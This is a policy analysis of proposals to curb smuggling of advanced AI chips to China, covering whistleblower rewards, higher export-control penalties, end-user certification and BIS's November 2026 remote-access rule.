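Some people who report chip smuggling can already earn a reward from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Its programme, which Congress created in 2020 and expanded in 2022, covers money laundering and sanctions violations. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. BIS has encouraged people to report export violations to FinCEN because smugglers often launder the proceeds or deal with sanctioned companies.

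But FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. IAPS points out that a civil penalty from BIS alone does not qualify, and neither does an export violation with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions.

The gap matters most in cases against large companies, which BIS often settles with civil fines. BIS's penalty against Applied Materials was $252 million. If an insider had reported that case and BIS alone had acted on it, FinCEN would have paid nothing, while the bill would have allowed a reward of $25 million to $76 million. But in a smuggling case that ends in a money-laundering conviction, the bill might add little to what a tipster can already claim.

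IAPS also thinks BIS could reach more potential informants than FinCEN because BIS already deals with exporters, distributors and freight forwarders. That advantage will shrink if BIS keeps cutting back its outreach to them.

### The SEC's record

The bill's sponsors modelled it on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Congress created the programme in 2010, and by June 2025 it had paid out more than $2.2 billion, according to Grunewald.

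In one of the best-known cases, insiders reported that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had withdrawn billions of dollars of customers' money to use in its own trading. The company admitted wrongdoing in 2016 and paid a $415 million settlement. Two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20 percent of the settlement. The misconduct had begun in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, so even in this successful case the reward came years after the violation.

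Estimates of how much the programme has raised differ. IAPS credits it with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. Grunewald infers a range of about $7 billion to $22 billion from the $2.2 billion paid in rewards, since rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The two estimates cannot describe the same period, because $2.2 billion would be 37 percent of $6 billion, which is above the legal maximum of 30 percent. Neither shows how much the SEC would have collected without rewards, since some informants would have come forward anyway and the SEC would have found some violations itself.

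Most tips produce no results. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, according to its annual report, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The agency paid awards to 47 people that year, mostly for information it had received much earlier.

Some evidence indicates that the programme also prevents violations. Grunewald writes that its effect is "understudied", but that existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance departments. Deterrence is hard to measure because a good programme can increase the number of violations regulators detect while reducing the number people commit.

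It is also unclear how far these findings apply to chip smuggling. The SEC mostly deals with companies that raise money in American markets, keep assets in the United States and expect to stay in business. A server builder such as Dell is in much the same position, but a reseller registered in Malaysia three months ago is not.

### A large firm and a foreign reseller

Suppose one insider reports a large company that pays a $50 million fine in full. Another reports a foreign reseller that BIS fines $5 million, but the reseller pays only $200,000 before it disappears.

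| | Large firm | Foreign reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Fine imposed | $50 million | $5 million |
| Amount collected | $50 million | $200,000 |
| Reward at 10 percent | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Reward at 30 percent | $15 million | $60,000 |

The reseller's fine is a tenth of the large firm's, but the reward for reporting the reseller is 1/250 as large. The insider who reported the reseller would have earned $500,000 to $1.5 million if it had paid its fine in full.

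Neither insider can count on a reward. If each thinks there is a one in 20 chance of a payment at the middle of the range, the tip about the large firm is worth $500,000 on average and the tip about the reseller $2,000. Few people would risk their jobs or their safety for $2,000.

Smugglers could also outbid the government. In the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, they could have paid an employee $100,000 to keep quiet, which is less than 0.1 percent of the order's value. The employee would get more than the maximum reward in the reseller example and would not have to wait years for it.

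The formula also ties rewards to fines alone. A tip that let officials stop a shipment or put a reseller on the Entity List could do more for security than a fine, but it would earn nothing unless BIS also collected a fine. The Senate version lists the forfeiture of property among the outcomes the programme is meant to reward, but its rules on eligibility and payment mention only fines, as do Kean's. If agents seized 300 smuggled servers from a shell company with an empty bank account, the servers might be the only thing of value in the case, and the bill provides no clear way to pay the person who led agents to them.

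Congress could fix this by adding a payment for recovered chips. At $1,000 a chip, a tip that recovered 2,400 H100s would earn $2.4 million. The government could easily afford that if it could sell the servers to a lawful buyer.

Singapore's $390 million server case shows how the current formula could fail, because a fine in a Singaporean court would not count towards an American reward. The arrests followed an anonymous tip, which IAPS cites as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, but the tipster might equally have been a competitor. The case still shows that some people will report smugglers without any promise of money.

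### Insiders at larger firms

Supporters of the bill accept that fines on small foreign resellers are hard to collect. Grunewald calls this the most notable concern about the programme and the hardest to predict. He replies that many companies in the chain are large and have a significant US presence. Most major server builders and distributors are headquartered in the United States, and foreign companies often have assets, customers or bank accounts there. TSMC, which Reuters reported could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, is one example.

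Cash rewards are a good answer for some cases. A large company's staff may know that a customer has no data centre, or that a manager approved an order after someone objected to it. Their evidence could start a case or change its outcome. For example, an email in which a salesperson warns the boss about a customer could provide the proof of knowledge that BIS reportedly wants before it fines a company. Companies that now avoid asking questions would have to worry that any employee who noticed could report it.

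The reply is weaker where smugglers have fooled an honest seller. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Georgia charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a California supplier for a Thai firm, and 600 of the servers contained controlled chips, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). An employee of such a supplier might notice something wrong with an order. But if the company believed the buyer's story, BIS would be unlikely to fine it heavily, and the reward would depend on what BIS could collect from the smugglers.

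The programme would therefore put the most pressure on the first few links in the supply chain, where American companies choose their customers and diversion is easiest to stop. Rewards would do much less to uncover what happens inside a reseller in Kuala Lumpur or a warehouse in Shenzhen. The bill might even push smugglers to rely more on small companies from which BIS could collect nothing.

Companies might also respond by telling their employees less. Business groups warned that earlier programmes would lead employees to take problems to the government before managers could fix them. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring on that second point, since IAPS reports that three-quarters of the agency's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to raise the matter internally.

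### False and low-value tips

Rewards could encourage people to exaggerate, and some reports will be malicious. The Senate version requires anyone seeking a reward to give the information under penalty of perjury, and lets the Commerce Department ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

These safeguards work best against people who want money. A distributor trying to damage a competitor does not need a reward, so it can have someone accuse the competitor anonymously, without swearing to anything. A ban is also hard to enforce against someone who does not give a name. BIS has to investigate before it can fine anyone, which protects innocent companies better, but even an unfounded investigation can take up a company's time and leave it with legal bills.

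Even honest tips take time to assess. If BIS received 1,000 a year, a small fraction of the SEC's total, and each took an analyst two days, the first review would require about nine full-time analysts. They would cost $4.4 million a year, based on the average cost of a post in the Commerce Department's budget request. If rewards averaged 20 percent of the money collected, BIS would have to collect $5.5 million a year from cases based on tips to cover that cost. A single large settlement would cover it for a decade or more, but in an ordinary recent year BIS imposed only about $6.5 million in civil penalties of all kinds.

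Investigations would take more work than reviews, and BIS's agents already have more cases than they can handle. The bill would add to their workload by requiring a formal investigation of every credible report, however minor. BIS would have to investigate a well-documented tip about a $20,000 shipment of laboratory equipment just as it would one about a thousand AI chips. IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context that agents would otherwise have to find for themselves. That is probably true of the best tips, and BIS could save time overall if it pursued them instead of weaker leads, but it would need the freedom to set the weaker ones aside.

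### Rewards for people who took part

Neither version of the bill expressly bars people who took part in a violation from collecting a reward. The securities law behind the SEC programme denies awards to anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department "may" pay, so it can refuse. Under Kean's, it "shall" pay, so a participant who met the other conditions could have a claim to at least 10 percent.

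Both versions disqualify people who obtained their information by criminal means, which might exclude some conspirators. But the exceptions for compliance staff also apply to this rule. On a literal reading, someone who stole documents could become eligible by giving the information to the company's chief legal officer and waiting 120 days. IAPS suggests that Congress narrow the exceptions.

A good reason to let some participants claim rewards is that a small smuggling operation may have no innocent insiders. The people who can explain how it works are the ones who forged the certificates or arranged the freight. The prospect of a reward might also make partners trust one another less. But it would tempt few of them, because the bill offers no immunity, and a smuggler who claimed a reward would be giving evidence of a crime that can lead to prison.

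Critics of reward programmes have also suggested that people might stage violations in order to report them. Grunewald replies that they would lose money. If a company pays a $10 million fine and its accomplice collects $1 million to $3 million, together they lose at least $7 million. An employee could still profit by causing an employer to break the rules and then reporting it, but Grunewald knows of no case of this happening under another successful programme.

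### The danger to informants abroad

The people with the most direct knowledge of smuggling often live in transit countries or in China, where the bill could do little to protect them. Its remedies come from American employment law, and a US judge has no practical way to make a reseller in Malaysia rehire a fired warehouse clerk. Neither version of the bill offers relocation, a visa or physical protection.

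Confidentiality is also harder to maintain in a small company. If only four people knew about a shipment, their employer could work out who reported it even without a leak. The Commerce Department could also share an informant's identity with foreign police, subject to whatever assurances of confidentiality it considered appropriate. That could endanger the informant in a country where smugglers have friends in the police.

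An informant in China would risk retaliation from the security services, and even receiving a reward could be dangerous because a large transfer from abroad would be hard to explain.

The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, so distance alone does not stop people from coming forward. But most people who report accounting fraud to the SEC do not have to fear a smuggling network or a hostile state. An informant who does would want a larger reward than someone at an American company, and the bill's formula would usually offer a smaller one.

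## Would higher penalties deter smugglers?

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act, which is before both chambers of Congress, would double the largest fine BIS can impose for most illegal shipments of AI servers. David Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that the current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A bigger fine should matter much more to a server builder that could pay it than to a small reseller whose assets are worth far less than the current maximum.

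### What a violator can lose today

In a civil case, BIS can fine a violator up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The first figure, from Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce adjusts levels of civil monetary penalties for 2025* (2025), is the $300,000 Congress set in ECRA in 2018, adjusted for inflation. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped officials from publishing the October 2025 price data legally required for an adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

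For AI chips, the penalty limit that applies is usually twice the value of the transaction. This is higher than the fixed-dollar limit for any transaction above about $187,000, and a single server with eight advanced chips generally costs more than that.

In a criminal case, someone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A court can exceed $1 million by fining an offender up to twice what they gained. Prison sentences are normally far below the maximum. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, suggest roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender who evades national security controls, and less for one who pleads guilty.

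Some other sanctions can hurt a company more than a fine. BIS can deny a company its export privileges, which cuts it off from goods that fall under US export rules. In April 2018 BIS did this to ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company, after finding that it had lied about disciplining staff over earlier violations. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

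Courts can also order a convicted smuggler to forfeit the goods and the proceeds. Peters said that forfeitures in BIS's criminal cases came to more than $81 million in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as his enforcement unit's $87 million budget. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a conviction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill to speed up decisions about the list.

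### Proposals to raise the penalties

| Bill | Sponsors | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5853, ECRA Penalty Increase Act | Keith Self (Republican) | Raises the civil maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million, or from twice to four times the transaction's value | House committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026 |
| S. 4883, the Senate version | John Kennedy (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) | Same increases | Introduced 24 June 2026 and sent to committee |
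| H.R. 8202 | Ryan Mackenzie (Republican) and Joaquin Castro (Democrat) | Extends the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten | House committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026 |

Rep. Keith Self wants violators to face "real, not symbolic, consequences", according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The text on the US Congress website shows that his bill would replace only two figures in ECRA and leave the criminal penalties unchanged. The new flat amount of $1.2 million would roughly match the maximum for arms export violations, a comparison Peters drew in his testimony. But for a large order of AI servers, the change that matters is the increase from twice the order's value to four times. The US Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would apply only to violations committed after it became law, so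 anyone who has already smuggled chips would face the old limits.

Mackenzie's bill would make punishment more likely rather than more severe by extending the time limit for bringing cases. Investigators can spend years tracing servers through several shell companies, and current law gives them only five years to bring a case. The longer limit would apply to both civil fines and prosecutions (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in 2024.

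None of these was among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the NDAA. They have also attracted less lobbying. In an August letter to House leaders about export controls in the NDAA, three conservative groups asked for the same three chip bills and did not mention penalties (Foundation for American Innovation, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, 2026).

### The smuggler's calculation

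The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An offender weighs the gain from getting away with a crime against the loss from getting caught, and multiplies each by its probability. If the gain is G, the loss is L and the chance of getting caught is p, the crime has no expected profit when

(1 − p) × G = p × L, or p = G ÷ (G + L).

Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $7 million and sells them in China for $10 million, for a profit of $3 million. The maximum fine is twice the value of the shipment, or $20 million. If the smuggler had to pay all of it, a 13 percent chance of getting caught would remove the expected gain (3 ÷ 23). If the government could collect only $2 million, the chance would have to be 60 percent (3 ÷ 5).

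| Maximum fine | Amount the government can collect | Chance of getting caught that removes the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (current law) | $20 million | 13% |
| $40 million (proposed) | $40 million | 7% |
| $20 million (current law) | $2 million | 60% |
| $40 million (proposed) | $2 million | 60% |

Doubling the maximum nearly halves the necessary chance for a company that can pay, and makes no difference for one that can't.

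Even a 60 percent chance of punishment may be too low to deter a smuggler. The formula applies only if a smuggler who gets caught loses the $3 million profit as well as the $2 million fine. A smuggler who has already moved the profit out of reach loses only the fine, and gains $1 million even if punishment is certain.

Nobody knows the real chance of getting caught, but Grunewald and Fist write that smuggling of US chips by people outside US jurisdiction "rarely" leads to criminal or civil penalties. If the chance were 2 percent, a smuggler would have to lose $147 million when caught to remove the expected gain. That is almost 15 times the value of the shipment, so a maximum penalty of four times the value would be far too low.

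The example leaves out prison and seizure. If the smuggler would give up $5 million to avoid a likely prison sentence, the total loss, including the $2 million fine, would be $7 million, and the break-even chance would fall from 60 to 30 percent. If agents instead seized the servers before the buyer paid for them, the smuggler would lose the $7 million purchase price on top of the fine, and the break-even chance would be 25 percent. With both prison and seizure, it would be 18 percent.

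These sanctions can deter people who couldn't afford a fine, but officials have to find the servers or arrest the smuggler first. An organiser who stays in Shenzhen is unlikely to go to an American prison. Penalties in the countries along the route may therefore matter more than another increase in American ones. Taiwan, where many of the servers originate, has moved to punish smuggling them to China with five-year prison terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

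The example also omits legal costs, lost business and smugglers' attitudes toward risk. It treats each shipment as a separate gamble, although many smugglers ship repeatedly.

### How the example compares with a real case

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a computer reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The indictment alleges that EarthMade, using false documents, routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. That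 figure is revenue, so it does not show how much profit the company made.

One of the alleged orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. The total is close to the $7 million purchase in the example. It would take around 40 orders of that size to reach $300 million. If each order had an independent 13 percent chance of being caught, the chance of completing all 40 would have been less than one in 200. So if the allegations are true, the chance of being caught on each order was probably much lower than 13 percent.

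The scheme may still have been risky, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also bring charges over earlier shipments. The risk therefore depends on the chance of eventually getting caught. A single case provides little evidence about that chance, because smugglers who got away do not appear in court records.

The civil maximum for $300 million of illegal sales would be $600 million, more than three times what EarthMade allegedly received from the shipping companies. Raising the limit to $1.2 billion would probably not change the decision of a reseller that size. Prison is a more credible threat than a larger fine. Lui faces up to 20 years, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026), though he has not been to trial and any sentence could be much shorter.

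Even a long prison sentence might not outweigh profits on this scale. At the example's 30 percent margin, a smuggler would earn $90 million on $300 million of sales. A smuggler who served six years in prison would have made $15 million for each year served, unless the government recovered the money. Forfeiture therefore matters at least as much as the length of the sentence.

### Is it better to raise the fine or the chance of getting caught?

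In Becker's theory, a larger fine and a higher chance of getting caught are close substitutes for deterring an offender who can pay the fine. The table below shows the expected profit on the same $10 million shipment. It starts from an assumed 5 percent chance of getting caught and again leaves out prison and seizure.

| | Company that can pay in full | Reseller that can pay $2 million |
|---|---|---|
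| Current maximum, 5% chance | $1.85 million | $2.75 million |
| Double the maximum fine | $0.85 million | $2.75 million |
| Double the chance to 10% | $0.70 million | $2.50 million |

Neither a larger fine nor better detection alone would stop a reseller. Better detection would help more, but it wouldn't make much difference without prison, seizure or forfeiture.

Offenders seem to respond to the chance of getting caught more than the theory predicts. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much stronger evidence that the likelihood of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. One reason is that many offenders give little weight to distant punishments. Another is that people often do not know the maximum penalty, so changing it cannot affect their decision.

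Most of that research is about street crime, and smugglers who set up companies in three countries presumably plan more carefully than burglars. Evidence from business regulation is closer, though the companies studied have more to lose than a shell company does. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as mills that had not been fined saw that it was willing to act.

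Unlike mills, smugglers can dissolve a company and reopen under another name, so BIS should not expect an effect of that size on them. The study does suggest that BIS could influence established distributors by fining a few of them, even under the present maximum. *What Works?* (2016), a review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime, is less encouraging about fines alone. It found the most consistent results where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections, penalties and education.

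Higher fines could still help with detection if Congress also passed the whistleblower bill. Larger fines would then mean larger rewards for insiders who report smuggling, provided that BIS could collect the fines.

### Companies that can pay

The Applied Materials case is the best evidence that the civil limit is too low, because BIS imposed the legal maximum. The $252 million fine implies illegal sales of about $126 million. Under the proposed limit, BIS could have fined the company up to $504 million.

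It is less clear that the bigger fine would have prevented the violations. The trade consultant Michael Ford attributes them to a misunderstanding of the regulations. A company that thinks its sales are legal will not weigh the fine against the profit. But it might spend more on checking its interpretation if a mistake could cost half a billion dollars.

Large companies that discover a violation must also decide whether to report it. Bosch reported its own violation, cooperated with investigators and added 66 compliance staff. According to Ford, Bosch received a significantly lower penalty and avoided prosecution. A higher maximum penalty would let BIS offer a larger discount for reporting. It would also make reporting more frightening, especially to a company that thinks BIS would never have found the violation. BIS could limit that problem by promising a specific discount in advance.

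BIS's settlements in early 2026 covered technical errors and record-keeping as well as deliberate evasion, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer* (2026) describes a broader trend of enforcement against smaller, specialised firms. Such a firm may have few assets but still plan to be in business in ten years, so a moderate fine or the loss of its export privileges could be a real threat. These penalties would be less of a threat to a reseller that closes after two shipments, because it has no future business to protect.

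Economists call an offender who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The government can respond by punishing an offending company's owners personally, or by holding a solvent company further up the supply chain responsible.

### How much should a seller have to know?

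Suppose a distributor sells 300 servers to a three-month-old Malaysian company, which sends them to China. The distributor never asked whether its customer had a data centre. Whether it is liable depends on the legal standard:

- **Strict liability:** the distributor is liable if its own conduct broke the rules, whatever it knew. BIS can already impose civil fines on this basis for many violations.
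- **Negligence:** the distributor is liable if a reasonably careful seller would have asked.
- **Wilful blindness:** the distributor is liable if it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this test in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*.
- **Wilful violation:** the distributor is criminally liable if it knew that it was taking part in something illegal.

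As in the Cadence case, BIS already treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness when a company ignores or avoids facts. The Senate investigators who urged BIS to treat uninvestigated red flags as knowing violations were therefore asking it to use its existing powers more aggressively, which would not require Congress to create a new offence.

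A negligence standard could remove a seller's incentive to avoid asking questions, because failing to ask would itself make the seller liable. One House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule so that chipmakers vet their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

BIS might remain reluctant to bring such cases. Grunewald and Fist suggest letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they can when a contractor defrauds the government. That would pressure solvent sellers even when BIS did nothing, but sellers would also have to defend themselves against weak claims.

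Technology companies prefer a narrower approach. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, an industry group, wants "meaningful penalties" for those who "knowingly violate" the controls, along with more resources for BIS. She opposes adding new mandates to already complex rules.

The industry reasonably worries that heavy fines will make sellers refuse lawful customers. Suppose a distributor expects to earn $1 million on a $10 million order. If the possible fine is $20 million, it would do better to refuse the order if it thought the chance of being fined was above 4.8 percent (1 ÷ 21). If the possible fine is $40 million, that threshold falls to 2.4 percent. The distributor could then reject a new cloud company in Malaysia that was almost certainly honest, but still sell servers to a long-established customer with worse intentions.

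A $20,000 site visit might settle the question. But under strict liability, a distributor that paid for the visit and was still deceived could face the same maximum fine as one that never checked. BIS can reduce the fine for a company with a good compliance programme, but the distributor cannot know in advance by how much.

Congress could pair the higher maximum penalty with a safe harbour, which would legally protect sellers that carry out specified checks and report what they find. The checks would have to be strict enough that a shell company with a rented office could not pass them. Small distributors would also need help to carry them out. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 39 to 5 to approve a bill that would provide assistance with complying with the Export Control Reform Act.

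## Should every buyer have to certify who will use the chips?

A safe harbour for careful sellers would probably start with an end-user certificate signed by the buyer. US rules require one for some AI chip sales but not others. Sellers could easily demand one from every buyer, but a smuggler can easily sign a false one, so the certificate's value depends on what the buyer has to prove.

### What a certificate contains

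An officer of the buying company signs the certificate. If another company will receive the goods, that company signs too. On BIS's standard form, the BIS-711, they state whether the recipient will use the goods itself, build them into another product or resell them. They also promise to report any change in the facts and not to resell the goods except as the licence allows.

A seller can make the certificate more reliable by verifying the signer's identity and tracing the company's owners. The certificate can name the building where the servers will run, so inspectors know where to go. It can forbid resale, or allow it only with the seller's consent. It can also give the seller and US officials permission to inspect the servers.

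A buyer who lies on the certificate can face liability, because US export rules forbid false statements to BIS, whether the buyer makes them directly or through the seller. But if the sale needs no licence, the certificate may never leave the seller's files, and it is less clear that the prohibition applies.

Local law can fill that gap. In Singapore's $390 million server case, the three men are charged with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. Without a false statement to a supplier, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. Requiring certificates for every sale would give prosecutors in other transit countries similar evidence, at least where fraud law resembles Singapore's.

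### Where no official saw the sale

When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS generally asks for a signed statement from the buyer. For sales to China, the applicant usually needs a statement from China's commerce ministry instead. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200s, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers only chips already on sale in the United States. It also requires applicants to show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers.

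When a sale needs no licence, no official reviews the buyer beforehand. BIS advises sellers to look for red flags, but it does not generally require them to get a certificate of who will use the chips. Until November 2026, most sales to locally owned companies in Southeast Asia's main data centre markets needed no licence. The 2023 rules required licences for sales to China and more than 40 other countries, and to companies anywhere with Chinese parents, but not to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur.

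The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed it did, but said it was not enforcing the country-based requirements on other buyers. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether the gap had existed. The 18-month figure is hard to explain, since only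 about 12 months passed between the announcement and BIS's clarification on 31 May 2026.

Even if the officials' account is correct, a shell company with a Malaysian owner on paper could buy servers without any US official reviewing the order.

### Proposals for certification and notification

Grunewald and Fist proposed two changes in 2025. The first was a set of voluntary "compliance-plus" measures for Nvidia and other exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. Sellers would verify customers' addresses, ask how and where they planned to use the chips, bar resale by contract, and regularly audit their distributors. They would also share their plans with BIS, which would periodically check whether sellers were following them. Grunewald and Fist acknowledged that these measures would work only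 with the industry's support.

The second proposal would require companies to tell BIS when more than 100 controlled servers or similar items changed owner or location, if the change involved a foreign company or place. Companies would report within a month of starting the transaction, and BIS would keep the reports in a database.

The threshold would cover the order for 300 servers that went through a Malaysian shell company, but not the order for 27 servers in the EarthMade indictment, unless BIS added up repeat orders. At the price in that indictment, a smuggler could buy 99 servers, with 792 chips, for about $28 million and stay below the threshold. BIS could count all of a buyer's orders over a year, but smugglers could divide them among several shell companies, so it would also have to total the orders for each owner and each site.

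The timing is a bigger weakness, because the servers may already be in Shenzhen a month after a transaction starts. BIS has used a stricter rule for some less powerful chips. Under a licence exception created in 2023, exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping them to China, and BIS could then require a licence. Advance notification for third countries would give officials a similar chance to stop a suspicious order without making them approve every sale. It would work only if BIS had enough analysts to read the notices in time.

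A seller's notice lets BIS compare orders from different sellers, while a certificate commits the buyer to a statement about who will use the chips, which officials can later check. A mandatory scheme could require the seller to attach the certificate to the notice.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS chose licensing instead. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule has four main parts: licences for five more countries, a control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, tighter rules for chip manufacturers, and the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

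Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers inside each country, so a Malaysian distributor needs a licence to sell to a Malaysian reseller. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If a government tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on that country.

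Final recipients or users are exempt if they are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. The exporter or other seller must report these sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment.

The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, which is a weak test of honesty. EarthMade, for example, is an American company. A smuggler might try to claim the exemption through an American company with a subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS would discover this from the reports only if it checked them.

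BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" but gives no country-by-country evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Prosecutors and journalists have described large diversions through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but there is less public evidence about Brazil. Even if BIS picked the right five countries, smugglers can move their shell companies elsewhere.

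The second part covers data centres and applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s (95 servers) or 333 B200s (about 42 servers). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Those chips would total about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

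Morrison Foerster explain how the rule deals with some obvious ways around the limit:

- An operator cannot simply split the chips between buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads over a network.
- A data centre that starts with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.
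- The rule still applies if someone builds the chips into a foreign-made machine, however small the American share of its value.

A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. If none of the five had other Chinese customers, each would be below the limit, although the company would have 3,500 chips in total. The company would struggle to train a single large model on all of them, and networking them for that purpose might make the operators' sites count as linked data centres under the rule. It could more easily use them for separate, smaller jobs.

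The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos social media users see. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on whether the operator knows what its customer is running.

After a short transition, data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit also need a licence to continue. BIS had earlier concluded, in 2009 and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule gets around that position by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of existing controls, but Morrison Foerster consider some of its claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

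The third part covers chip manufacturers and builds on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example through a BIS-approved designer. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country where AI chips need a licence. TSMC reportedly received the orders for Huawei's chips through another Chinese design company, and a strict presumption might have stopped those orders.

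The rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. In practice this comes close to mandatory certification for many sales, because a seller can hardly rule out a Chinese owner or a large Chinese customer without asking the buyer for a statement.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, and that it was consulting affected businesses (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). BIS will need the Singapore government's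 help to verify what applicants say about themselves.

### How a false buyer passes a paper check

Suppose the distributor in the earlier example does ask its three-month-old Malaysian customer for a certificate before selling it the 300 servers, each with eight H100s. The certificate gives the company's name, the address of a rented office, the signature of its only director, and a stated use of providing cloud services to local businesses.

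The seller finds the company in the Malaysian registry. The company is not on the Entity List because US officials have never heard of it. The director's passport is genuine. The director owns all the shares, so the company has no Chinese parent. The only false statement on the certificate is how the chips will be used, which the seller has not checked.

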